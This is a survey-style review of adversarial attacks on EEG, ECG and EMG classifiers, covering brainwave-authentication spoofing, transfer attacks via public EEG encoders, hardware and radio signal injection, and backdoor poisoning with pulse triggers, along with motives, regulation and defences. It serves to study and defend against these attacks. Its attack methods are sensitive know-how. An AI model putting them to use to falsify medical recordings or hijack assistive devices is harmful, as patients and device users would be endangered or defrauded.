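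Resting-state checks fail even without an attack. They accepted 46% of recordings made during the other two kinds of task, provided that the attacker matched the signal's amplitude. Altering the recordings lowered the acceptance rate, because the program that alters them cannot leave a recording unchanged. For checks that use visual stimuli, the alterations raised the acceptance rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. Motor-imagery checks largely resisted the attack.

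Tapal and Bagley attribute the difference to how much people's recordings overlap. At rest, one person's brain activity varies so much from moment to moment that it often resembles someone else's. Imagined movement produces a more consistent pattern over the motor areas, and small alterations do not turn one person's pattern into another's. Recording length may also contribute. The motor-imagery recordings lasted four seconds and the others about 0.65 seconds, and a longer recording gives a steadier estimate of how the signals from different electrodes vary together.

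The resting-state checks failed with all three classifiers in the study, which supports the view that the classifier did not cause the failures. But the task alone does not make a check secure. When Tapal and Bagley left out the logarithm on one motor-imagery dataset, acceptance of impostors' unaltered signals rose from 0% to 81%. The choice of classifier also mattered for visual stimuli. A linear support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the user and everyone else, accepted 1% of the program's forgeries but 19–20% of those from two generative networks. The perturbations in those forgeries were large, at 32–48% of the size of the original signal.

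Motor imagery works less well as a password when the user returns on another day. In the one motor-imagery dataset with two sessions, the equal error rate rose from 7.6% within a session to 35.4% between sessions. This is the error rate at the threshold where a check wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the real user. The attack still succeeded only about 5% of the time, but the threshold used was so strict that it would probably reject the real user on more than a third of attempts.

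Tapal and Bagley recommend never using resting-state checks. For visual stimuli, they propose, but did not test, showing a new sequence at each login and requiring P300 responses at the matching moments, which an old recording would not contain. They regard forging a person's response to a new sequence as an open problem, but the fixed template from *Tiny noise, big mistakes* suggests that an attacker who can see the sequence might do it by adding a similar template to a stolen recording at the right moments.

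### Attacking through a public encoder

In August 2026, Cong and colleagues attacked private models without querying them. Each model was a public EEG encoder with a classifier trained on top. The attacker downloaded the same encoder and collected 20 labelled recordings per class for the same task, but never saw the private model, its training data or its outputs.

The encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, called features, and recordings of the same class tend to have similar features. The attacker averages the features of the 20 recordings in each class, then scores a new recording for each class by how similar its features are to that class's average. This gives the attacker a stand-in for the hidden classifier, from which they can compute a loss and a gradient without having to train a model.

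Suppose there are only two features, with averages of (3, 1) for imagined left-hand movement and (1, 3) for imagined right-hand movement. A left-hand recording at (2.5, 1.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the left-hand average and 0.76 to the right-hand one. If a perturbation moves its features to (1.8, 2.2), the similarities become 0.85 and 0.93, and the stand-in's answer changes from left to right. The private classifier has different weights, but it must separate the same classes using much the same features, so its answer will often change too.

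The full method, SW-ProxyCE, also rescales each feature direction by its spread within the classes. It does this because features vary within a class, for instance between people, and most of this variation may lie in a few directions that carry little information about the class. A handful of recordings gives a poor estimate of the spread, so the attack moves each variance 40% of the way towards the average variance before rescaling. It then takes a single FGSM step with ε = 0.1 standard deviations.

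The correction accounts for about a third of the attack's effect. Across six motor-imagery models, using class averages alone reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 13.7 percentage points. Plain rescaling did not improve on this, with a reduction of 13.6 points, while the corrected version reduced accuracy by 20.1 points. Training a substitute classifier on the same few recordings reduced it by only 8.7 points, so the simple averages worked better with this little data.

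### How well the attack transfers

The main test covered three tasks: motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection. For each task, Cong and colleagues built private models on three general-purpose encoders (LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod), trained them in two ways, and tested them both on new people and on people from the training data, giving 36 configurations in total. In half of these, the developer trained only a linear layer on the unchanged encoder's features. In the other half, the developer also retrained the encoder, which is called full fine-tuning.

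| Private models | Balanced accuracy before attack | Under SW-ProxyCE | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 60.4% | 37.5% | 22.9 |
| Linear layer only | 57.3% | 25.5% | 31.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.5% | 49.5% | 14.0 |

For comparison, the researchers ran an attack that distorts the encoder's features as much as possible, regardless of the task or its classes, based on *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025). It reduced balanced accuracy by only 5.9 points on average. Features can change a lot without crossing the boundary between two classes, so the 20 labelled recordings per class help an attacker mainly by showing which direction to move the features.

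Full fine-tuning more than halved the average damage, presumably because it changes the features that the attacker relies on, but it is an unreliable defence. A fully fine-tuned LaBraM model for seizures lost only 3 points when tested on people from its training data, while the corresponding motor-imagery model fell from 49.8% to 4.6%. Outside the 36 configurations, Cong and colleagues also tested MIRepNet, an encoder pre-trained for motor imagery. Models built on it lost 44 to 48 points with a linear layer and 49 to 60 points after full fine-tuning. Before the attack, they were the most accurate motor-imagery models in the study, so a developer would have good reason to choose this encoder.

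In the main test, the attacker's recordings came from the same dataset as the target's, with the same equipment and procedure. A real attacker may have to use recordings from elsewhere. Cong and colleagues tried this for motor imagery, with 74 recordings per class from one person in another dataset. The attack still worked but was weaker, with an average drop of 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 for 20 recordings per class from the target's own dataset and 30.3 for 100.

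SW-ProxyCE also uses the true label of each recording it alters, which someone intercepting live EEG does not know. Zhang and Wu use the model's own prediction instead, but an attacker cannot get that without queries. The attacker could guess the label from the class averages, but a wrong guess may push the recording towards the correct answer. The attack would therefore probably do less damage to a live BCI than these figures suggest. It is better suited to stored files whose contents the attacker knows, such as an EEG with a known seizure.

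### Should developers release EEG encoders openly?

Public encoders save a great deal of work. LaBraM's developers trained it on more than 2,500 hours of EEG from about 20 datasets, according to *NeuroTTT* (2025), far more than most laboratories could collect for a single task. *NeuroTTT* uses the official weights of LaBraM and CBraMod to test its own method for adapting such models. Open weights also make independent comparisons possible. *LaBraM at Scale* (November 2026) reports results for several released encoders on 16 datasets.

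Products built on the same public encoder share a weakness, even if their developers have no connection. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes this threat for other kinds of data. It assumes an attacker who downloads a public encoder and wants to make every model built on it give a chosen answer, even after fine-tuning. SW-ProxyCE is untargeted, so it causes errors without controlling which wrong answer the model gives. A targeted version for EEG would be more dangerous.

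Developers may lose accuracy if they avoid the more exposed design, in which only a linear layer is trained on top of a public encoder. *LaBraM at Scale* tested the official LaBraM encoder on 16 datasets. Training only a linear layer worked better on eight of them, and full fine-tuning worked better on seven. Training only a linear layer also takes less computation and data, which is much of the appeal of a public encoder for a small clinic or laboratory.

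Withholding the weights would stop this attack on new encoders, but an attacker could still query the finished product and train a copy, as Jiang and colleagues did. Secrecy would not protect encoders that are already public, and it would make weaknesses harder for outside researchers to find. The case for it is therefore weak at present, especially since the transfer attack still requires a way to alter the victim's signal.

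Repairing a shared encoder could also protect the models built on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to harden a released encoder once so that it stays robust in many later tasks, though it does not deal with biosignals. Meanwhile, anyone releasing an EEG encoder could first run an attack like SW-ProxyCE on a few typical tasks and publish the results with the accuracy figures. Developers could then consider the risk when choosing an encoder and deciding whether a linear layer is safe enough for their product.

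## Could an attack reach a real patient or device user?

An attack could reach a real patient or device user, but there appears to be no public record of one outside a laboratory. Researchers have put false signals into working ECG, EEG and EMG equipment, and some of these signals changed a classifier's answers or took over a device. The largest effects came from signals strong enough to mask the body's own. Small, computed perturbations have so far done much less damage through real hardware than when added directly to the digital data.

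### What the attacker needs besides the mathematics

An attacker who can edit a stored recording needs little more than the file and a model for computing the perturbation. Attacking a live signal also requires getting near the equipment, timing the perturbation and getting it through the electronics.

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* why earlier attacks on EEG, including their own, are very hard to carry out. The attacker must know when each trial starts and add a different perturbation to each channel. In a real product, one program may handle both preprocessing and classification, leaving no point between them to insert a jamming module.

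Ono and colleagues list other obstacles that ECG equipment adds. The perturbation must get through the filters without disrupting the software that finds individual heartbeats, since many classifiers work on one beat at a time. Tall peaks in the perturbation make that software count heartbeats that never happened, which can cause random errors instead of the ones the attacker wants. The perturbation must also be large enough that the converter does not round most of it away.

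The body also limits the attacker, because skin and skull conduct electricity. A voltage that enters at one point on the scalp also appears at neighbouring electrodes, so the attacker can't choose each channel's perturbation freely. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) includes a model of this spread in its attacks on EEGNet, and more than half of those attacks still succeeded. The spread was simulated rather than measured during an attack on a real head, but the result suggests an attacker doesn't need full control of every channel.

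### Motives and incidents

Money is the most plausible motive for attacking an ECG. Han and colleagues point to falsified insurance claims, and Ono and colleagues describe several kinds of healthcare fraud. A patient could hide an arrhythmia to avoid paying for treatment, or hospital staff could invent one to bill for extra procedures. A manufacturer could build the attack into the device. Insurers and pharmacies might profit too, but they rarely handle the equipment and would need an accomplice. Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most likely attackers, because they handle the devices and may learn how the classifier works.

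Sabotage is a more likely motive for attacking brain and muscle interfaces. A wrong command could steer a wheelchair into danger. A paralysed person whose speller keeps typing the wrong letters may give up on it and lose their only way to communicate.

Criminals could also use a device to extort money from its user or maker. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* reports more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all industries in the first nine months of 2025, and warns that neurotechnology companies may become prominent targets. But ransomware doesn't require an adversarial example, because it works by locking data or systems until the victim pays.

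The real cases in that review concern other equipment. For example, intelligence agencies intercepted network hardware in transit and implanted monitoring devices, and one type of contactless access card had a backdoor. The closest medical precedent is a set of laboratory experiments, cited in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms* (Hossen, Tu and Hei, 2023), in which electromagnetic interference could make heart implants withhold pacing or deliver shocks.

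The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence of safety. A successful attack leaves an ordinary-looking trace and a wrong answer, and most people would assume the model had made a mistake.

### Adversarial heartbeats through a wire

In 2021, Ono and colleagues ran what appears to be the first hardware test of adversarial examples on ECG. They tried to make a healthy person's heartbeats look like premature beats from either the upper part of the heart (class S) or the ventricles (class V).

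Their perturbation, which they call an adversarial beat, is a waveform b shorter than a heartbeat. They choose b to maximise

average of log p(t | heartbeat + shifted b) − λ · (strength of b at frequencies the filter removes)

Here t is the target class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. As in *ECGadv*, the average covers random shifts so that b works at any position. It also covers many heartbeats so that b works on any beat. In simulation, the adversarial beat for class S succeeded 65.4% of the time, with an amplitude of 0.19 on a scale where each heartbeat runs from 0 to 1. The one for class V succeeded 56.2% of the time and needed an amplitude of 0.40.

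For the hardware test, Ono and colleagues attached an electrode to the chest of one healthy volunteer. They wired a signal generator between the sensor and the converter that digitises the ECG. The generator monitored the heartbeat for five seconds and then sent adversarial beats in the same rhythm. Each recording lasted two minutes and contained about 150 heartbeats and 40 injections. The table gives the average number of beats in each class over ten recordings.

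| Injected signal | Classified as normal | Classified as the target | Classified as anything but normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138.6 | – | 11.6 |
| Adversarial beat for class S | 124.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial beat for class V | 112.6 | 3.1 | 48.5 |

Ono and colleagues count this as about five successes in 40 attempts for class S and three for class V. Even without an attack, the classifier put almost 12 normal beats per recording in class S, more than the attack added. The success rate was far below the 65.4% in simulation, partly because the generator adjusted the length of its beats to an average heart rate and could not match each beat exactly.

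The attack on class V worked better as sabotage than as a targeted attack. It raised the number of beats outside the normal class from about 12 to 48, almost one extra for each injection, but most of them fell into classes the attacker had not chosen. Some may be false beats that the beat-finding software added, since the total beat count also rose from 150 to 161.

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that an ECG specialist would notice the noise. They conclude that the attack requires physical access to the sensor and inside knowledge of the classifier.

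### False brain waves by radio

A radio attack works without a wire because parts of the recording equipment act as antennas. The attacker varies the strength of a radio wave to follow the shape of the fake brain wave. The radio wave oscillates far too fast for the EEG device to record. But no amplifier is perfectly linear, so the device's amplifier adds a small term proportional to the square of its input. Squaring the radio wave produces a slow voltage that follows the wave's strength, and the device records this voltage as if it came from the brain.

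Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used this method on research-grade, open-source and consumer EEG devices. They made a virtual keyboard type any character they wanted, crashed a drone and made a meditation interface report false meditative states. They did not need access to the EEG data.

*Brain-Hack* is the most convincing demonstration that an outsider can control a BCI, but the attack works by overwhelming the brain's much weaker signal with false waves, not by adding an adversarial perturbation. The decoder correctly classifies the signal it receives, so making it robust to small perturbations would not stop the attack.

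Four months earlier, Hossen and colleagues published a related attack on seizure detection. They placed EEG electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity like a scalp, and injected signals from about one metre away. They scaled the recorded interference to a range comparable with real EEG and added it digitally to recordings from a public dataset. Noise in the frequency range of slow brain waves reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.2% to 20%. Since one recording in five showed a seizure, the network was classifying every recording as a seizure.

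The attacker in this test knew nothing about the model. But the noise only caused false alarms, and Hossen and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide seizures. In Mohammadi and Zarei's digital attacks, hiding seizures was harder than causing false alarms.

### The radio attack on an EMG armband

Muscle signals are much stronger than EEG, so they are harder to overwhelm. Hongyi Xie's July 2025 preprint, *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, estimates that doing so would take 10,000 to a million times more transmitter power than for EEG. Xie instead computed a smaller perturbation against EMGNet and sent it by radio to a Myo armband.

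The attack uses PGD but averages the gradient over time and over the eight electrodes. The resulting perturbation keeps the same frequencies over time and is identical on every electrode, so the attacker can transmit it continuously without knowing when a gesture starts. Xie compared it with random noise and with a fixed false signal in the style of *Brain-Hack*, all at the same power.

| Transmitted signal | Accuracy at 1 metre | Accuracy at 3 metres |
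|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Fixed false signal | 71.2% | 94.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 58.3% | 86.4% |

Accuracy without an attack was 97.8%. At one metre, random noise alone caused more than half of the loss in accuracy, and the computed perturbation lowered accuracy by another 17 points. The perturbation made a bigger difference in targeted attacks, where it produced the attacker's chosen gesture 25% of the time, compared with 1% for noise and 5% for the fixed signal.

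These figures may be unreliable because the preprint is inconsistent. Its discussion gives the accuracy at one metre as 39.5%, but that is the size of the drop in percentage points. It also reports the same figure, 58.3%, at one metre for two different transmitter powers. It gives the perturbation as 1–10% of the EMG's amplitude, but its signal-to-noise ratios of 10–20 decibels correspond to 10–32%.

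Xie also assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and tested the attack only in a room without obstacles. The preprint proposes shielding, anomaly detection and adversarial training as defences, but Xie did not test any of them.

An attacker might instead target the wireless link that carries EMG data to a computer. Szczesniak monitored the link of an EMG recording board and identified the three frequencies it switched between, but discussed sending false signals only in theory.

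### Changing what the user sees

An attacker can also disturb the brain activity that a BCI measures, without tampering with the electronics. In the study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, seven volunteers played the video game Pong by imagining throwing or kicking a ball. When the paddle and ball flickered at random intervals, the average score fell from 17.1 to 8.0, and all seven did worse.

The flicker weakened the 8–12 Hz EEG rhythm that motor-imagery decoders rely on, which may explain the lower scores. It may also have made the ball harder to follow, but scores fell in a simpler exercise with a stationary ball too, from an average of 6.3 to 3.7 (the paper prints 3.17, apparently with two digits swapped).

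Upadhayay and Behzadan's data do not clearly support their conclusion that the attack works better under time pressure. They divided the losses in the simple exercise by the maximum score of 12, but the losses in the game by each player's normal score. Dividing both by the normal score gives average losses of 41% in the exercise and 51% in the game, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

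Upadhayay and Behzadan did not optimise the flicker against a decoder, so their experiment shows that a BCI is sensitive to its surroundings but does not show that someone can steer it. The attacker also needed control of the game. They suggest that flickering lamps might work too, but did not test this.

### Backdoors planted with short pulses

Much of a backdoor attack takes place during training. The attacker slips a few altered recordings into the training data, each with the same added pattern and the attacker's chosen label. The trained model works normally until the pattern appears in a new recording, then outputs that label. The attacker could be someone who collects the data or who publishes a poisoned dataset for others to use. Developers rarely inspect raw EEG by eye and can easily miss a few odd recordings.

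Meng and colleagues (2023) used a train of short pulses as the pattern. It resembles ordinary electrical interference, so an attacker might be able to create it around the electrodes during recording. They started the pulses at random times in the training examples so that the model would respond whenever the attacker switched them on. Poisoned recordings equal to 4% of the training set were generally enough for a 60% success rate on the error and motor-imagery tasks. On the P300 task, 1% was enough for an 80% success rate.

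The backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary tests. In an earlier version of the study, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) poisoned EEGNet for the error task with recordings equal to 10% of the training set. Its accuracy without pulses was 65.5%, the same as before the poisoning. With pulses at a fifth of the EEG's standard deviation, the poisoned network gave the attacker's answer in 76.8% of trials, compared with 5.2% for a network without the backdoor.

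Many EEG systems subtract the average of all channels from each channel, which removes an attack pulse that is identical on every channel. Meng and colleagues avoided this by adding pulses to only 10–30% of the channels, which worked about as well or better. Retraining the model on a small amount of data from the new user lowered the attack's success rate but did not remove the backdoor.

Meng and colleagues added all the pulses by computer and left physical injection for future work. A physical version looks feasible, because Hossen and colleagues got similarly simple waveforms into an EEG device by radio. However, no test of the complete attack appears to have been published.

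### Why not simply replace the signal?

Sceptics can object that anyone with enough access to add a perturbation could do something simpler. A patient who wants a normal ECG could put the sensor on a healthy friend. Hospital staff who can wire a generator into a sensor could probably swap the recording or falsify the report. A saboteur could jam the device or disable it with a strong electromagnetic pulse, which, according to *Threat Vectors*, works from much further away than precise manipulation. *Brain-Hack* supports this objection because it took over three BCIs by supplying false brain waves rather than by exploiting a classifier's sensitivity to small changes.

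An attacker might still perturb a recording instead of replacing it because, as *ECGadv* points out, a comparison with the patient's earlier ECGs could expose a replacement. A slightly perturbed recording would probably pass. It also gives a dishonest insider an excuse, because an auditor would see what looks like the patient's genuine ECG and blame the model for the wrong diagnosis.

Another reply is that some attackers cannot replace the signal. A weak transmitter may be unable to overpower the EMG signal, and the armband preprint suggests that a computed perturbation makes better use of limited power. Someone who poisons a public dataset may have no access to the victim's recordings before the attack. Digital signatures can reveal changes to a file after the device has signed it, but they don't protect against a false signal that entered at the electrode.

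The sceptics are probably right about most attackers who only want to disrupt a device, because noise or jamming is easier and needs no knowledge of the model. Perturbations offer the clearest advantage in fraud with stored recordings, where software makes the decision and the file must still pass as the patient's own. The attacker can also edit the recorded values directly, which avoids the obstacles that weakened the hardware attacks.

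### What regulators ask of makers

Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will find and fix security weaknesses. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, finalized in 2023 and revised in June 2025, recommends that they submit a threat model, a security risk assessment, a list of software components and the results of security tests. It also recommends checking the integrity of incoming data, which can detect an edited file but not a false signal coming from the electrode.

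The FDA's separate guidance on AI-enabled device software lists attacks on the model itself among the risks that makers should consider, including data poisoning and "model evasion", which covers adversarial examples. The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025 and planned to finalize it in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Such guidance is not binding, even when final.

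Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. A medical device that relies on AI generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, a minimum robust accuracy or a test that a device must pass.

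As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028. A month later, the Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the EU's existing medical-device rules, which would weaken Article 15's direct effect on these devices.

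Many consumer devices fall outside these medical rules. An EEG headset for games or meditation is usually not a medical device, so Article 15 covers it only if it has another use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recognising emotions.

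## Why do such small changes work?

Researchers have three main explanations, all from work on images. The perturbation's many tiny effects on the model's output may add up. Models may rely on patterns that predict the label but have no physiological meaning. Or models may have learned from too few recordings of too few people. Biosignal experiments support the first explanation best. They also show that ECG and EEG models pick up physiologically meaningless patterns, but nobody appears to have shown that attacks exploit these patterns. Small datasets and differences between people explain little on their own.

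### Many tiny shifts add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small changes because they behave almost linearly, and a linear score adds up a very large number of inputs. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

Take a linear score with n weights, all of size w but some positive and some negative. An attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so all the contributions add up:

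shift from the attack = n · ε · w

Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε mostly cancels out. Its typical shift is

shift from random noise = √n · ε · w

The attack therefore moves the score √n times as far as random noise does. An EEG trial with 22 channels and 1,125 samples per channel has 24,750 values, so the factor is about 157. With w = 1 and ε = 0.005 standard deviations, the attack shifts the score by 124 and random noise shifts it by 0.8.

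If the EEG values were independent, the score's standard deviation across trials would be 157. The attack would shift the score by about 0.8 standard deviations, while changing each EEG value by only half a percent of its own standard deviation. This is a rough guide, because real EEG values are correlated.

Real weights also differ in size, which lowers the factor for an L-infinity budget. If only 1% of the weights were nonzero, the factor would be about 16. For an L2 budget, the factor is √n whatever the weights are.

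Zhang and Wu's random-noise control supports this for EEG. In the motor-imagery task, the noise and the attack were both about 5% of the EEG's amplitude, but the noise lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while the attack lowered it by 51. Cong and colleagues also found that most models stayed close to their normal accuracy under Gaussian noise.

Rehman and Shafique's results also support the near-linearity. They found that the damage from 20 steps of PGD and from one step of FGSM differed by less than one point on EEGNet. PGD would do much more damage than FGSM if EEGNet were strongly nonlinear within the budget.

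A network's vulnerability depends on how it weights its input values as well as on how many it receives. Rehman and Shafique gave EEGNet and ShallowConvNet the same 24,750 values, yet ShallowConvNet kept far more of its accuracy under the same attack.

### Decoders without deep learning fail too

If accumulation is the main cause, older decoders should be vulnerable too. A July 2026 audit of motor-imagery decoders tested this with PGD, using the same public recordings of nine people as Rehman and Shafique.

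One of the two older decoders combines common spatial patterns (CSP) with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). CSP learns the weighted channel sums whose power differs most between the imagined movements, and LDA separates the resulting power values with straight boundaries. The other older decoder, filter-bank CSP, does the same in several frequency bands.

| Decoder | Clean accuracy | Points lost at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy left at ε = 1.0 |
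|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59.4% | 25.7 | 3.0% |
| CSP+LDA | 58.6% | 33.5 | 0.3% |
| Filter-bank CSP+LDA | 61.7% | 24.4 | 2.7% |

CSP+LDA lost more performance than EEGNet, and filter-bank CSP+LDA lost about as much as EEGNet, so deep learning is not the cause of the vulnerability, at least on this task.

The effects of small changes add up almost linearly in these older decoders, even though power depends on the square of the signal. If a perturbation has the same shape as the filtered signal and 1% of its amplitude, it raises the power by about 2%, because the change at each sample increases the power.

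### How much larger does random noise have to be?

The same audit also tested EEGNet with random noise and simulated faults. To compare these with the attack, we need to know which norm the attack's budget of 0.25 uses. It is almost certainly L2, because that norm fits the audit's mathematical bound on the network's output. Also, Rehman and Shafique lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 35 percentage points with an L-infinity budget of only 0.005, so an L-infinity budget of 0.25 should have left almost no correct answers.

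The sizes in the table are estimates. They assume trials of 24,750 values with a standard deviation of one, and noise levels given in standard deviations.

| Change to the signal | Approximate L2 size | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0.25 | 25.7 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.1 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.25 | 39 | 16.2 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.5 | 79 | 30.9 |
| High-beta noise (a band of fast brain rhythms), level 0.5 | 79 | 31.9 |
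| A tenth of the channels lost | 50 | 15.6 |
| A quarter of the channels lost | 79 | 24.5 |
| Amplitude halved | 79 | 29.6 |

Interpolating between the noise levels suggests that Gaussian noise had to be about 260 times as large as the attack to do the same damage. Under an L-infinity budget, the factor would be less than two, and computing a perturbation would hardly be worth the effort.

For a linear score, the expected factor is 157. A somewhat higher figure makes sense because random noise pushes some trials towards the right answer, while an attack pushes all of them away from it. The agreement is only approximate, since EEGNet is not linear and the sizes are estimates, but it is good evidence that the small changes accumulate.

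The damage depends on more than the size of the change. Shifting each trial by 32 samples changes nearly every value, yet it lowered EEGNet's performance by only 1.7 points. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every moment, so such shifts have little effect on it.

The audit applied all these changes after preprocessing, as the attack did. Real faults occur before preprocessing, which may reduce some of them. For example, standardising each trial would undo a uniform halving of the amplitude.

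### Features that predict the label but mean nothing

The second explanation is that training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to a person and that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, call this the most unifying explanation they know. Han and colleagues suggested something similar for ECG. Clinicians look at coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave, which small perturbations barely change. Han and colleagues did not test which features their network used.

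Later experiments show that ECG networks will use a meaningless feature if it predicts the label well enough. Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, added a recording artefact to 98% of the training ECGs that showed a heart attack and to 2% of the others. They did this with three artefacts: mains hum, a calibration pulse and a filter that removes fine detail. The artefact then flipped 75–91% of the networks' heart-attack predictions. After a language model edited the networks' weights to switch off this shortcut, the artefact flipped at most 2%.

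*PhysioTRACE* describes a similar experiment on EEG. EEG voltages are measured relative to a reference, so changing the reference changes the waveform but not the brain activity. The researchers trained a classifier on data in which the reference was associated with the diagnosis. When they reversed the association on the same test recordings, the classifier's AUROC fell by 0.20–0.22. A control classifier trained without the association was unaffected.

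These experiments don't show whether such features cause adversarial examples. The researchers planted the shortcuts, and the associations may be stronger than those in ordinary data. Neither study tested the link by running PGD before and after removing a shortcut. If robust accuracy rose afterwards, the shortcut would explain at least part of the vulnerability.

Wiedeman and Wang came closer to such a test by training groups of ECG networks with a penalty for learning similar features. If ordinary networks share the same fragile features, the penalty should make it harder for one perturbation to fool the whole group. On the PhysioNet recordings, these groups did better than ordinary groups under strong PGD and SAP attacks. The result fits the explanation, but a more varied group could be harder to fool even if all its features were physiologically meaningful.

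Some attacks seem to work through meaningful features. In Zhang and Wu's P300 attack on EEGNet, most of the perturbation's energy was at 3–5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds, about where one would expect a P300 response. In their attack on ShallowCNN, the energy was spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies. The template that fools a steady-state speller resembles a faint version of the brain response the speller is built to detect. In the EEGNet and speller attacks, the attacker probably forges a small amount of the real feature, which a model cannot simply learn to ignore.

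The differences between networks also help explain a result on the P300 task. Perturbations made on DeepCNN resembled those made on EEGNet, and they transferred to EEGNet much better than perturbations made on ShallowCNN did.

### Small datasets and differences between people

Biosignal datasets contain few recordings relative to the number of values in each one. In the motor-imagery dataset, each person contributed 288 trials per session, and each trial can contain 24,750 values. The trials therefore cover very few of the directions in which a recording could change, and a model's response to changes in the other directions may be largely accidental. According to Wiedeman and Wang, early research on images attributed adversarial examples to such gaps in the data.

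The EEG evidence does not suggest that more data would solve the problem. Cong and colleagues attacked encoders trained on large collections of EEG, and models built on those encoders were still vulnerable. Large datasets have not protected image networks either. Goodfellow and colleagues used 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each far smaller than an EEG trial, and FGSM still fooled one of their networks 89% of the time, although it was allowed fairly large changes to each image.

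None of these comparisons varies only the amount of data. A better experiment would train the same decoder on increasing numbers of recordings and attack each version with the same budget. Han and colleagues raised this question for ECG in 2019 but did not answer it.

Differences between people are easier to assess, because Zhang and Wu trained some decoders on data from the person they were tested on and others on data from different people. If these differences caused the vulnerability, decoders trained and tested on the same person should have resisted the attack better.

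| EEGNet on the P300 task | Clean accuracy | Under attack | If every answer were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same person | 81.7% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Trained on other people | 69.9% | 30.9% | 30.2% |

The attack reversed nearly every answer in both cases. The allowed perturbation may have been too large to reveal a modest difference, but training on the same person did not make the decoder robust. It did improve accuracy on unperturbed signals, by 12 points on this task and 22 on motor imagery.

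### Adversarial weakness and ordinary unreliability

Many biosignal models fail on ordinary noise, even without an attacker. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, movement of the patient or the electrodes lowered the F1 score of ECG networks by about 0.1 to 0.2, while slow drift of the baseline lowered it by less than 0.04. EEG foundation models have had little testing of this kind, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026).

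*Assessing the Resilience of sEMG Classifiers to Sensor Malfunction and Signal Saturation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested conventional classifiers on EMG signals from nine people making 13 gestures. It simulated an overloaded amplifier, which clips the peaks of the signal, and the loss of one of the five sensors. The best classifier was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Its accuracy was still about 95% when clipping limited the signal to a tenth of its standard deviation, and at least about 89% with any one sensor missing.

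Those figures are probably too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues cut each recording into windows that overlapped by 80% and split them randomly between training and testing, so many test windows were nearly identical to training windows. When they tested on a different session, accuracy fell from 92–93% to 61–63%. People had removed and reattached the sensors between sessions, which reduced accuracy far more than losing a sensor did.

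An attack and an ordinary fault can look alike if accuracy is the only measure. In the July 2026 audit, strong noise and a tiny PGD perturbation each lowered EEGNet's accuracy by about 30 points. Noise mostly destroys information, so at worst the decoder guesses, which gives about 25% accuracy on four classes. The attack adds false information, so it can push accuracy below that level. At a budget of 1.0, still far smaller than any of the noise in the table, it reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 3%.

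The two weaknesses probably share some causes. A model that relies on mains hum or a particular electrode position can fail when the equipment changes, and an attacker could imitate that change. But passing a noise test is only weak evidence that a model can resist attacks, because random noise almost never points in the most harmful direction. Training on noise has the same limitation. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on random noise, FGSM still fooled it 86–90% of the time.

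The remedies also differ. Recalibrating an EMG classifier after the user puts the sensors back on should recover much of the lost accuracy, because the classifier can learn the new positions. Zhang and Wu's EEG decoders had already been trained on data from the person they were tested on, but the attack still reversed nearly all their P300 classifications.

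## Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training helps, but only partly. EEG decoders trained this way keep more of their accuracy under attack, even on people not in the training data. The protection is reliable only against perturbations similar to those used in training, and the training often reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered signals. There is less evidence for ECG. A 2025 study of children's ECGs used adversarial training mainly to reduce the number of recordings needed, and did not test the resulting model against attacks.

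### Attack the model, then update it

*Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, defines the method as integrating adversarial examples into the training process. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, with one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which FGSM or PGD approximates. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each recording. One training step goes as follows:

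1. Take a batch of recordings with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and attack the network in its current state.
3. Hold the adversarial examples fixed, keep the original labels, and compute how the loss changes with θ.
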